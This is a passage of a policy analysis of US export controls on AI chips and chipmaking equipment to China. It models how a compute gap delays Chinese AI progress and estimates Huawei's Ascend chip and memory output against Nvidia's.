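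The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. BIS already refuses to license these chips for China, so the bill would mainly stop a president from changing the policy as quickly as happened with the H200. The bill would also give Congress more oversight of chip exports. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House requested the bill's provisions on Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres. These provisions could settle some of the doubts about BIS's authority.

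Under the Match Act, which covers chipmaking machines, American officials would first negotiate with allies to restrict sales to China by companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. The administration would then have to impose US controls on those companies. An earlier version of the bill would have banned the companies from maintaining restricted machines that Chinese factories already own. The current version would instead require them to get American permission, which is a significant concession because the machines need regular servicing to keep working.

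Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would require exported advanced chips to have a way to track their location or check that they are still where the buyer said they would be. Nvidia and other companies had objected that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. A few days before Scott's decision, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the location of Nvidia's chips for government audits.

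## Theory: how fewer chips should slow AI development, and why they might not

All these rules are based on the assumption that a developer with fewer chips will take longer to reach a given level of AI capability. A short formula gives a rough estimate of the delay, which depends heavily on how easily new methods spread between developers. Some critics think the restrictions help the country they target.

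### From fewer chips to later models

A shortage of chips slows experiments as well as training and inference. Most new ideas fail, and a lab with a tenth of the chips can test fewer of them, or must test them on models so small that the results may not hold for large ones. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) include this effect in the forecasting model they present in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that spending on compute produces better algorithms as well as bigger training runs, so slower growth in compute holds back both. They also assume that AI cannot keep improving algorithms by itself without more compute, which is a stronger assumption now than it was in 2025.

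Large training runs also compete for chips with a developer's other work. Epoch AI's Josh You estimated in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A training run of 10²⁷ operations would have occupied about half of them for three months, leaving too few for experiments and customers.

Inference has become part of training too. In reinforcement learning, the developer runs the model on a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever worked. American developers now use more than half of their computing resources for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

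A company that lacks the chips to serve more users also earns less money to spend on its next model. Epoch AI attributes the fast growth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute to their rising revenue and funding. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what those two earn, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. But most of the six give their best models away, so a lack of chips explains only part of the difference. Extra revenue would also help them less than it helps an American company, because the law limits which chips they can buy.

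### A simple model of the delay

Researchers often combine hardware and algorithms into one quantity, called effective compute. If a new method halves the computation needed to train a model of a given ability, it doubles the developer's effective compute.

Suppose that a leader always has R times as much compute as a follower, that both use the same algorithms, and that the effective compute of each grows G-fold a year. The follower will match the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown R-fold. This takes ln R / ln G years, where ln is the natural logarithm. In months:

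delay = 12 × ln R / ln G

For R, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that the top American labs have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad.

G is harder to choose. The compute used in the largest training runs grew about 4.5-fold a year between 2010 and 2024. That growth alone would make G 4.5 and the delay 22 months, but algorithms also improved, which reduced the compute needed for a given ability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) describes as standard an older estimate that the compute needed fell threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. That makes G 4.5 × 3, or 13.5, and the delay 13 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models that were given different tests on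 a single scale, and from this Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. That makes G 27 and the delay 10 months.

The delay depends only weakly on R. With G at 13.5, doubling R from 16 to 32 adds about three months, and halving it to 8 removes about three. A rough estimate of R is therefore good enough for most purposes. Stricter controls also have diminishing returns, because each additional three months of delay requires halving the follower's compute again.

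The estimated delay depends most on the assumption that the follower gets every new method as soon as the leader does. At the opposite extreme, the follower's methods could be as out of date as its models. It would then need as much hardware to build a given model as the leader once did, and could catch up to that model only by adding hardware. The delay in that case should be calculated with only hardware growth included in G.

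| Hardware growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | Delay if the follower gets new methods at once | Delay if its methods are as old as its models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | None | 22 months | 22 months |
| 4.5-fold | 3-fold | 13 months | 22 months |
| 4.5-fold | 6-fold | 10 months | 22 months |
| 2.5-fold | 6-fold | 12 months | 36 months |

The last row uses Epoch AI's figure for recent growth in the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide. That rate is probably too low for the leading labs, whose compute has grown faster than the world's. But the row shows that secrecy matters more when computing power grows slowly, because a follower that can't learn the leader's methods has to wait for better hardware. In this example, it waits three years.

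The formula also assumes that R stays constant. If the restrictions make the follower's compute grow more slowly than the leader's, R rises every year, and the size of the gap depends on how one measures it. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes two measures: how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, and how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Suppose R is 16 now and the leader's effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, but the follower's grows only sixfold. The gap is then 13 months by the first measure and 19 months by the second. Most published figures use the first measure, so they can understate the effect of a recent restriction.

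R also depends on whether it compares the compute of countries or of individual labs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A government that gathered its country's chips in one lab could give that lab a much better ratio than the ratio of the national totals.

Finally, some methods work better at large scale, so a follower gets less from them even if it knows exactly how they work. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each word. In this example, the design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations but 4 times as efficient in one of 10²⁵. If the benefit grows steadily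 in between, a follower whose runs are a sixteenth the size of the leader's loses a further factor of about 1.4 in efficiency, which adds one or two months to the delay.

### Faster progress in 2026

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave unusually direct evidence about G in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026 (Kaplan 2026). He wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains in ability. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable in the world at release, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform*, this figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov points out there that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more.

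About 40,000 H100s running at 30% of full speed could do 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. The leading developers own or rent far more chips than that. If the final training run needs so few, a shortage mostly hurts developers earlier, by limiting the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. But such a small final run would weaken the idea that export controls work by making big training runs impossible. The spread of methods would matter more, since a rival that learned Anthropic's methods could apparently build a very good model with a modest number of chips.

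Progress has also sped up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded from internal data and staff interviews that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR's researchers confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and thought that much of the speed-up came from AI doing research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

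OpenAI's data support the same conclusion. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. This doesn't translate directly into a value for G, because models with similar loss can differ in ability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on an index of ability and GPT-4o scored 127, according to figures from Kaplan in ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

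In the formula, doubling the speed of progress doubles ln G, which cuts a 13-month delay to between six and seven months. But the follower would be no closer in ability, because it would still have a sixteenth of the leader's effective compute, and each month of delay would represent twice as much progress. The delay would shrink only if the follower sped up as well, which may not happen if the leader's gains come from using unreleased models in its own research.

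### Does scarcity make developers more efficient?

People who think the restrictions backfire usually cite DeepSeek. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Chinese labs are adapting to hardware limits instead of being held back by them. It attributes DeepSeek's cheap, competitive models to better memory management and synthetic data (training data generated by AI) rather than to the most advanced chips. Engineers with fewer chips have more reason to look for such savings.

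Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, replies that better algorithms multiply the value of compute rather than replace it. If DeepSeek publishes a way to halve the cost of training, American labs can use it on 16 times as many chips, and R stays the same. To cancel out a 16-fold disadvantage, Chinese developers would have to be 16 times as efficient as American ones. At Epoch AI's rate of sixfold a year, that is 19 months of the field's progress, all of which they would have to keep secret.

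Labs with less compute are also unlikely to make discoveries faster overall. ChinaTalk cites an argument by Epoch AI's Anson Ho that there is little reason to expect them to, since labs with more compute can run more experiments. Scarcity can still change what engineers work on. A team short of chips has a strong reason to make inference cheaper, so it may catch up on price sooner than on ability.

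### A protected market for Chinese chipmakers

A ban on Nvidia's best chips gives Huawei customers it might not have won in open competition. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) argues that continued controls would let increasingly capable Chinese chips replace American ones. Sales pay for developing better chips, and more users help find faults in the software. China might eventually not need imports, in which case the controls would have slowed it only temporarily and left the United States with a lasting competitor.

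A ban on Nvidia chips helps Huawei if a lack of customers is holding it back. But if Huawei lacks EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory, more orders will mostly lengthen its waiting list. Restrictions on chips are therefore much less likely to backfire if the restrictions on chipmaking equipment also work.

Anthropic adds that Beijing was already spending heavily on its chip industry years before the controls. Beijing can also protect Huawei by limiting imports itself. Brookings reports that when Beijing approved some purchases of newly available American chips, it attached conditions meant to further its push for self-reliance. Lifting the American restrictions might therefore not open the Chinese market. Over a decade or more, however, the argument is harder to dismiss, because with guaranteed customers and steady funding, Chinese firms could eventually produce the missing machines and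 memory too.

### Cheap copying

A follower can spend less than a leader because it knows which ideas worked and can skip most of the failed experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Followers can also pay less for datasets and practice problems for reinforcement learning. According to ChinaTalk, frontier labs pay a premium for the newest ones, which sellers often offer more widely a few months later at a much lower price.

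This could matter a lot, because data may account for more of the progress than algorithms in the narrow sense. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of published methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer methods 3.7 times. But their runs used at most 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of a 10²⁶-operation run, and the proportions may differ at full scale.

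A developer can also copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, Hindustan Times reports. A company can do the same with a rival's model if it can collect enough answers.

IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months by which American labs' extra compute should put them ahead. In the formula, halving the delay is equivalent to reducing R from 16 to 4, so distillation would help Chinese labs as much as having four times as many chips. The remaining 6.5 months or so would be close to the average gap of seven months that Epoch AI measured. Beren (2026) disagrees, arguing in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that distillation gives a model a useful start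 in reasoning but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

MIRI estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute could match today's best model in 8 to 12 months without buying more chips. But a commenter on the LessWrong version of MIRI's essay objected that the result relies on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could easily beat them on efficiency, so the estimate may be a poor guide to how quickly a follower can match a well-made model.

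Copying limits what tighter chip controls can achieve. If a developer can reproduce a model within eight months of its release, taking away more of the developer's chips won't put it much further behind until it has too few to copy with. Anthropic argues that effective distillation requires a minimum amount of compute. Copying is also a poor way to overtake the developer being copied. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. One reason, according to a Chinese news outlet it cites, was that distilling Claude would at best keep narrowing the gap and make it difficult to get ahead.

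### Lost sales

Chip companies fund research from their revenue, so losing a large market could slow the development of the next generation of American chips. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, has made similar arguments for years. The controls shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's largest chip market, a loss that Brookings also emphasises.

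The loss is smaller when chips are scarce. TSMC's advanced lines are fully booked and memory is in short supply, so Nvidia can sell other customers most of the chips it doesn't send to China. If supply catches up with demand, each lost Chinese sale will cost Nvidia more revenue, and the argument will become stronger.

During a shortage, selling chips to China also leaves fewer for American AI developers, though China's gain matters more. Suppose American labs have 16 units of compute and Chinese labs have one. If one unit moves from the American labs to the Chinese ones, the Americans lose about 6% of their compute and the Chinese double theirs. R falls from 16 to 7.5, and with G at 13.5 the delay falls from 13 months to 9.

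### What a delay is worth

Some of the disagreement about export controls is about when AI will become decisive. In a January 2026 article that Brookings discusses, President Biden's former national security adviser Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman asked whether progress would accelerate towards superintelligence (AI that is much better than people at all mental work) or plateau for a long time. If superintelligence is close, they argue, the United States should tighten its controls throughout the chip supply chain, as far as it can enforce them.

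Brookings took the other view in February 2026 and said that progress had plateaued. The speed-up that METR found has undermined that claim, but the argument could still apply if superintelligence is a long way off. In that case, a delay of about a year may not be worth the loss of a huge market and the growth of a Chinese competitor.

The case for strict controls may depend on whether decisive AI arrives before China has a chip industry that no longer needs imports. If it does, the restrictions will still be working when they matter most, and any boost they give to Huawei will come too late. Otherwise, the United States will have used up its influence before the critical period. The speed-up of 2026 makes it more likely that AI will come first, which favours strict controls. However, AI could also help Chinese engineers develop chips faster, so the two dates are not independent.

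The value of a lead also depends on how quickly anyone can use it. Armed forces take years to absorb AI, so a lead of a few months means almost nothing to them, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. Anthropic, however, thinks a government could start using a new military capability within weeks. That seems more plausible for hacking, where the model needs little besides a computer and a target, than for weapons that soldiers have to learn to use.

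A lead could also give American developers time to make AI safer. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If no lead ever seems large enough to allow slowing down, having one does little to help safety work.

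### How large a lead, and by what means

Anthropic wants the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It proposes to do this by stopping smuggling, closing off foreign data centres, restricting chipmaking equipment more tightly and preventing distillation. Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs, so it would benefit commercially from all of these measures.

The formula suggests that chip restrictions alone would be unlikely to produce such a lead. Anthropic cites an estimate that stronger restrictions would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If G is 13.5 and methods are shared freely, that ratio gives a delay of 11 months. A 24-month delay would require a ratio of about 180. Reaching the upper half of Anthropic's range therefore also depends on keeping methods and model outputs away from Chinese labs.

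Chatham House also concludes that chip controls alone will largely fail. It cites smuggling, gains from better algorithms, and the growing importance of using AI across the economy. Its strongest evidence is that China has produced very good models under the restrictions. This shows that the controls didn't stop Chinese AI, but not how much sooner those models would have appeared without them.

Chatham House would keep export controls and add compute thresholds, limits on what people can ask advanced models to do, and checks on who uses them through the cloud. A developer would find it harder to evade all of these than any one of them. But other countries would have to adopt compatible rules, and Chatham House thinks American policy has been too erratic for allies to plan around.

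## Factory and engineering evidence: what China can make for itself

Restrictions on foreign chips slow Chinese AI only as far as Chinese factories can't make replacements. Huawei designs the country's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. SMIC increasingly makes the processors for them, and the memory company CXMT is trying to supply the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's and that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Memory currently limits Huawei's output more than processors do.

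### Huawei's chips beside Nvidia's

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has a total processing performance (TPP) of 8,000, down from about 12,000 for the Ascend 910C, its main AI chip of 2025. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025) suggested that SMIC and other Chinese factories were struggling to make powerful chips in quantity, and that TSMC had made most or all of the earlier Ascend processors.

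Epoch AI's explanation is similar. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 has two of about 400. Defects are scattered over a wafer, so larger dies are more likely to contain one, and more of the wafer is wasted. If 70% of SMIC's 137-square-millimetre phone chips worked, the same density of defects would leave about 35% of 400-square-millimetre dies working and 18% of 665-square-millimetre ones.

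The 950 comes in two versions. The 950PR has slower, cheaper memory and is mainly for processing a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data. The 950DT has faster memory for training models and for generating answers, which requires reading the model's parameters repeatedly.

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* gives the Huawei specifications below. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second.

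| Chip | Release | 8-bit petaflops | 4-bit petaflops | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | None (0.75 at 16 bits) | None | 128 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 1 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 | 2 | 144 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 (planned) | 2 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 2 | None | 80 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 5 | 13.5 | 288 | 8.0 |
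| Nvidia Rubin | Late 2026 | 17.5 | 35 | 288 | 22 |

Nvidia's B300 does nearly seven times as many 4-bit operations a second as Huawei's 950DT but has only twice the memory speed. Huawei is therefore closest to Nvidia on inference that is limited mostly by memory speed.

Both McGuire and Epoch AI forecast that the gap in processing would widen to about 17-fold by 2027. Epoch AI's figure compares Nvidia's Rubin with Huawei's 950. In September 2026, Huawei brought the 960DT forward by three quarters, to early 2027. If it arrives on time, Rubin will do about nine times as many operations as the 960DT, which is still a wider gap than today's. Huawei has only announced the 960 so far and has not disclosed who will manufacture it or on what process, as Clubic's *Huawei dévoile ses nouvelles puces IA et accélère son offensive contre NVIDIA* notes.

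Ascend chips also use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work. According to Blablová and Rahman, the 910C draws 700 watts and Nvidia's B200 draws 1,000, but the B200 does three times as many 16-bit operations a second, or about twice as many per unit of energy. TrendForce relays a figure of 600 watts for a Huawei card built on the 950PR. Even if that card runs at the chip's full speed, it does about 40% less work per unit of energy than Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

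Lower prices used to make up for some of this. Epoch AI assumed prices of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, at which both chips offer the same memory speed per dollar. But The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reports that Huawei has since raised its quoted price to more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000. Compared with a 950DT at that price, a $40,000 B300 offers nearly twice the memory speed and six times the 4-bit operations per dollar.

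### How fast Nvidia's chips improve

Huawei has to catch up with Nvidia, whose products keep getting better. In January 2026, Del Sozzo and colleagues measured how quickly Nvidia's data-centre GPUs improved from the mid-2000s to 2025. They calculated separate growth rates for each number format, both for the best GPU of each year and for the whole range. Mixing formats makes progress look nearly twice as fast, because chips are faster with shorter numbers.

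Speed on 32-bit numbers doubled every 1.67 years, a little slower than the 16-bit rate. Speed on the 64-bit numbers that scientists use took between two and almost four years to double. Prices doubled about every five years and power consumption only every 15, so most of the improvement came from doing more computation per watt.

The study also estimates the performance gap between the chips that the export rules restrict and the best chips they let China buy. The gap was 23.6-fold, and allowing the H200 could shrink it to 3.54-fold. These ratios match those between a chip with a TPP of about 56,000, close to a B300, and the H20 and H200 respectively. At the study's 16-bit growth rate, 23.6-fold is about six and a half years of progress and 3.54-fold is about two and a half. Both conversions probably overstate the time, because TPP includes the gains from Nvidia's recent move to 4-bit arithmetic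 and the 16-bit growth rate does not.

Besides Nvidia's exports, Chinese developers can use Huawei's 910C, which on paper has five times the H20's TPP. The gap between a B300 and the best chip available in China was therefore closer to fivefold even before the H200 decision. DeepSeek's tests put the 910C's real performance at about 60% of an H100's, which makes the gap somewhat wider, but the larger problem was getting enough 910Cs.

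### Linking weak chips into large machines

Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. In the CloudMatrix 384, it connects 384 of its 910C chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard system connects 72 GPUs in one rack. Huawei's system delivers about 290 petaflops at 16-bit precision, compared with 162 for a rack of 72 B200s. That is 1.8 times the computing power from more than five times as many chips. Huawei's chips draw about 269 kilowatts and Nvidia's draw 72, excluding cooling and the links between chips.

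Those links are hard to make both long and reliable. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech to a Huawei conference, Xu (2025) explained that copper cables can connect at most two cabinets. Optical cables reach further but are less reliable. Huawei's equipment therefore checks each optical path for faults and, if it finds one, switches to another path within about 100 nanoseconds, before the software detects the fault. Xu said that this and other changes made the links 100 times more reliable, but gave no failure rates.

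Optical links also need a lot of power. In the Atlas 960E, a planned machine with up to 4,096 chips, Huawei will replace about 48,000 conventional optical modules with 5,500 units placed closer to the processors. TechRadar's *Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD aims to surpass Nvidia AI hardware in China* reports that this saves more than 550 kilowatts. That is over 130 watts per chip, so the conventional modules must use at least that much. *华为全联接大会* (董, 2026) reports that Huawei expects the machine to be available 99.8% of the time, which allows about 17 hours of downtime a year.

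Performance becomes harder to predict as the machines grow. In the CloudMatrix 384, as in Nvidia's rack, every chip can send data at full speed at the same time. Epoch AI explains that Huawei can't maintain this in the Atlas 950, which is designed for 8,192 chips, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full machine. Data going from one pod to another shares the route with other traffic and may have to wait. Programmers therefore have to assign the tasks that exchange the most data to chips that are close together.

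This suits mixture-of-experts models better than some others because their parts can be spread over many chips that send each other very short messages, so slow links matter less. But Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge how well the full machine would work, and the version it exhibited in July 2026 had 1,024 chips.

The smaller system has found customers. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that Huawei had deployed just over 300 by September 2025 and more than 1,000 a year later. If these systems are all full-sized, they contain at least 384,000 chips. Connecting chips in this way makes them more useful for large jobs, but China's supply of computing power still depends on how many chips Huawei can make.

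### Estimating Huawei's output

Huawei doesn't publish production figures, so analysts estimate its chip output from the supply of parts. For processors, they can multiply the number of wafers by the dies on each and by the yield, then divide by the two dies in each chip. For memory, they can divide the available HBM stacks by the number each chip needs. In both cases they subtract chips that fail during packaging, and the lower result is the limit on how many chips Huawei can make.

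Epoch AI estimates how many more AI chips Huawei can make from its memory stockpile. Chinese companies bought about 13 million 16-gigabyte HBM stacks before the US ban of December 2024, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% of them, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. By the end of 2025, Huawei had made about 300,000 of its older 910B chips, which use four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, which use eight. If one chip in five fails in packaging, this production used up 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Huawei also used smuggled memory in 2025, which left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000.

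Adding the other sources of memory gives the estimate for 2026:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpile and earlier smuggling | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Huawei's total is 1.5 million chips. Epoch AI puts their computing power at 880,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the rounded figures above add up to. It expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips worth 23 million H100-equivalents. Measured by computing power, Huawei's output is about 3.8% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% at the extremes of the uncertainty ranges. Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales for April to June 2026 imply about 5%.

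*AI and the American Dream*, Feith's (2026) testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP) that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, or 1–2% of the 6.89 million for the United States. This share is lower than Epoch AI's partly because IFP compares Huawei with the whole country, while Epoch AI compares it with Nvidia. But IFP's estimate of Huawei's output is also lower. Even its upper figure is equivalent to only 400,000 to 550,000 H100s, depending on the number format used for the conversion.

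Estimates for 2025 varied even more. McGuire lists the US Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 Chinese AI chips and other reports of 300,000 to 400,000 from Huawei, while Epoch AI now estimates 800,000. Some of the confusion comes from counting dies as chips. For example, IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, enough for at most 800,000 finished chips. Analysts also disagree about how much smuggled memory Huawei gets. Epoch AI infers its estimate of smuggled memory from unusually high revenue at two distributors and calls it highly speculative.

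Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches its forecast HBM capacity only at the end of each year, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Together, these timing assumptions cut its estimate of how many chips Huawei can make with Chinese HBM in 2026 by three-quarters.

These factors affect the comparison with Nvidia less than they affect the chip counts. In December 2025, McGuire tested a scenario in which Huawei made 800,000 chips that year, twice the highest public estimate at the time, and two million in 2026. Even in that scenario, Huawei would reach only about 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026.

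### Why memory is the limit

Huawei has had more processor dies than it could turn into finished chips. It obtained about three million dies from TSMC through shell companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. These were enough for 1.4 to 1.5 million 910Cs, and SMIC was making more. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would come to limit production. McGuire cites its estimate that Huawei could have had 1.5 million dies in 2025 but completed only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked memory. That count of finished chips now looks low, but later evidence supports the conclusion that memory was the main constraint.

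Huawei's choices in 2026 make most sense if memory is scarcer than processors. It put slower memory in about half of its chips, even though this makes the same processor much less useful for training and for generating answers. Chinese chipmakers pay several times the normal price for HBM on the grey market, The Standard reports, and Huawei raised the 950DT's price by 20–50% in two months as memory costs rose. Little HBM is left for other buyers, since the four largest American chip designers took more than 90% of the world's supply by value in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

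CXMT planned to start limited production of HBM3E, the type of memory used in the B300, by the end of 2026. But only 20–30% of its output works, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. CXMT therefore needs roughly two to four times as many wafers as SK Hynix to make the same amount of memory. In tests, its HBM3E also performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation of memory.

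Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 therefore looks optimistic. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) found in November that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. Without those 240,000 chips, Huawei's output would be about 760,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3% of Nvidia's.

China's HBM shortage should be much less severe by 2028. Epoch AI uses a SemiAnalysis forecast that the capacity CXMT devotes to HBM will grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. To isolate the effect, it assumes that Huawei has only Chinese HBM and compares Huawei's output with Nvidia's. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so it produces about 200 times as much computing power. In 2028 Nvidia would have only 11 times as much memory but get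 nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so it would still produce about 100 times as much overall. Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents that year. Measured by memory speed, which is a better guide to inference capacity, its output would be 3.2% of Nvidia's.

Bringing the 960DT forward does little to change this. It has twice the 950DT's computing power but also twice the memory, so Huawei gets no more computing power from each gigabyte. While memory is scarce, Huawei can make only half as many 960DTs as 950DTs.

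Getting more from each gigabyte requires better processors, which are harder for SMIC to make without EUV machines. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Rubin. Huawei plans to stack two layers of processor circuits in its AI chips from 2030, but Nvidia expects to do something similar in 2028 with denser layers.

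Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 in an optimistic scenario where 18 times as many Chinese wafers go to HBM as at the end of 2026. That would be a large increase, but at most 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. The calculation is rough and depends on Epoch AI's guesses about one chip's specifications.

### Did the controls speed up localisation?

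CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* dates China's most ambitious programme to replace foreign chips to 2014 and 2015, well before the controls. The government has since spent an estimated $150 billion on it. The target was for China to make 70% of the chips it uses by the end of 2025, but the share reached about 30%. Chinese customers generally preferred foreign products because they were better.

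CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that the controls gave these customers a reason to switch, because a company that might lose its foreign supplier will put up with an inferior Chinese one. The best evidence comes from chipmaking equipment. Before the controls, Chinese firms had only 10–15% of their home market despite years of subsidies. Their share reached 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, and they now supply 40% of the machines for etching and for depositing thin films.

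Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls. That shows Beijing can build an industry without being provoked, but it doesn't explain why Chinese chipmakers started buying local equipment when they did. The controls probably sped up that switch. However, CSIS thinks the gains were mostly in equipment for older kinds of chips, so they do little to help SMIC make advanced processors.

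Not every Chinese success came from the controls, either. CXMT made a profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss a year earlier, while a worldwide shortage pushed up memory prices. It would have had much of that money to invest even without the controls.

Market share can be a misleading measure of how many AI chips a country can make for itself. Suppose a country buys 900,000 foreign chips and 100,000 of its own. If a ban cuts imports to 100,000, the local share rises from 10% to 50%, even though local factories make no more chips than before and the country gets 80% fewer in total. Something like this has happened in China. Nvidia's share of the market has fallen from about 90% to close to zero, while Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI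 chip revenue* (2026).

Huawei's output is growing, but more slowly than the world's. By Epoch AI's figures, it made nearly twice as many chips in 2026 as in 2025, but their total computing power rose by only about two-thirds because the 950 is weaker than the 910C. Worldwide, the computing power of AI chips sold grows about 2.5-fold a year. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports that Huawei has said it outsells Nvidia in China, but Huawei can do so and still fall further behind in computing power. Chinese developers make up part of the difference with smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

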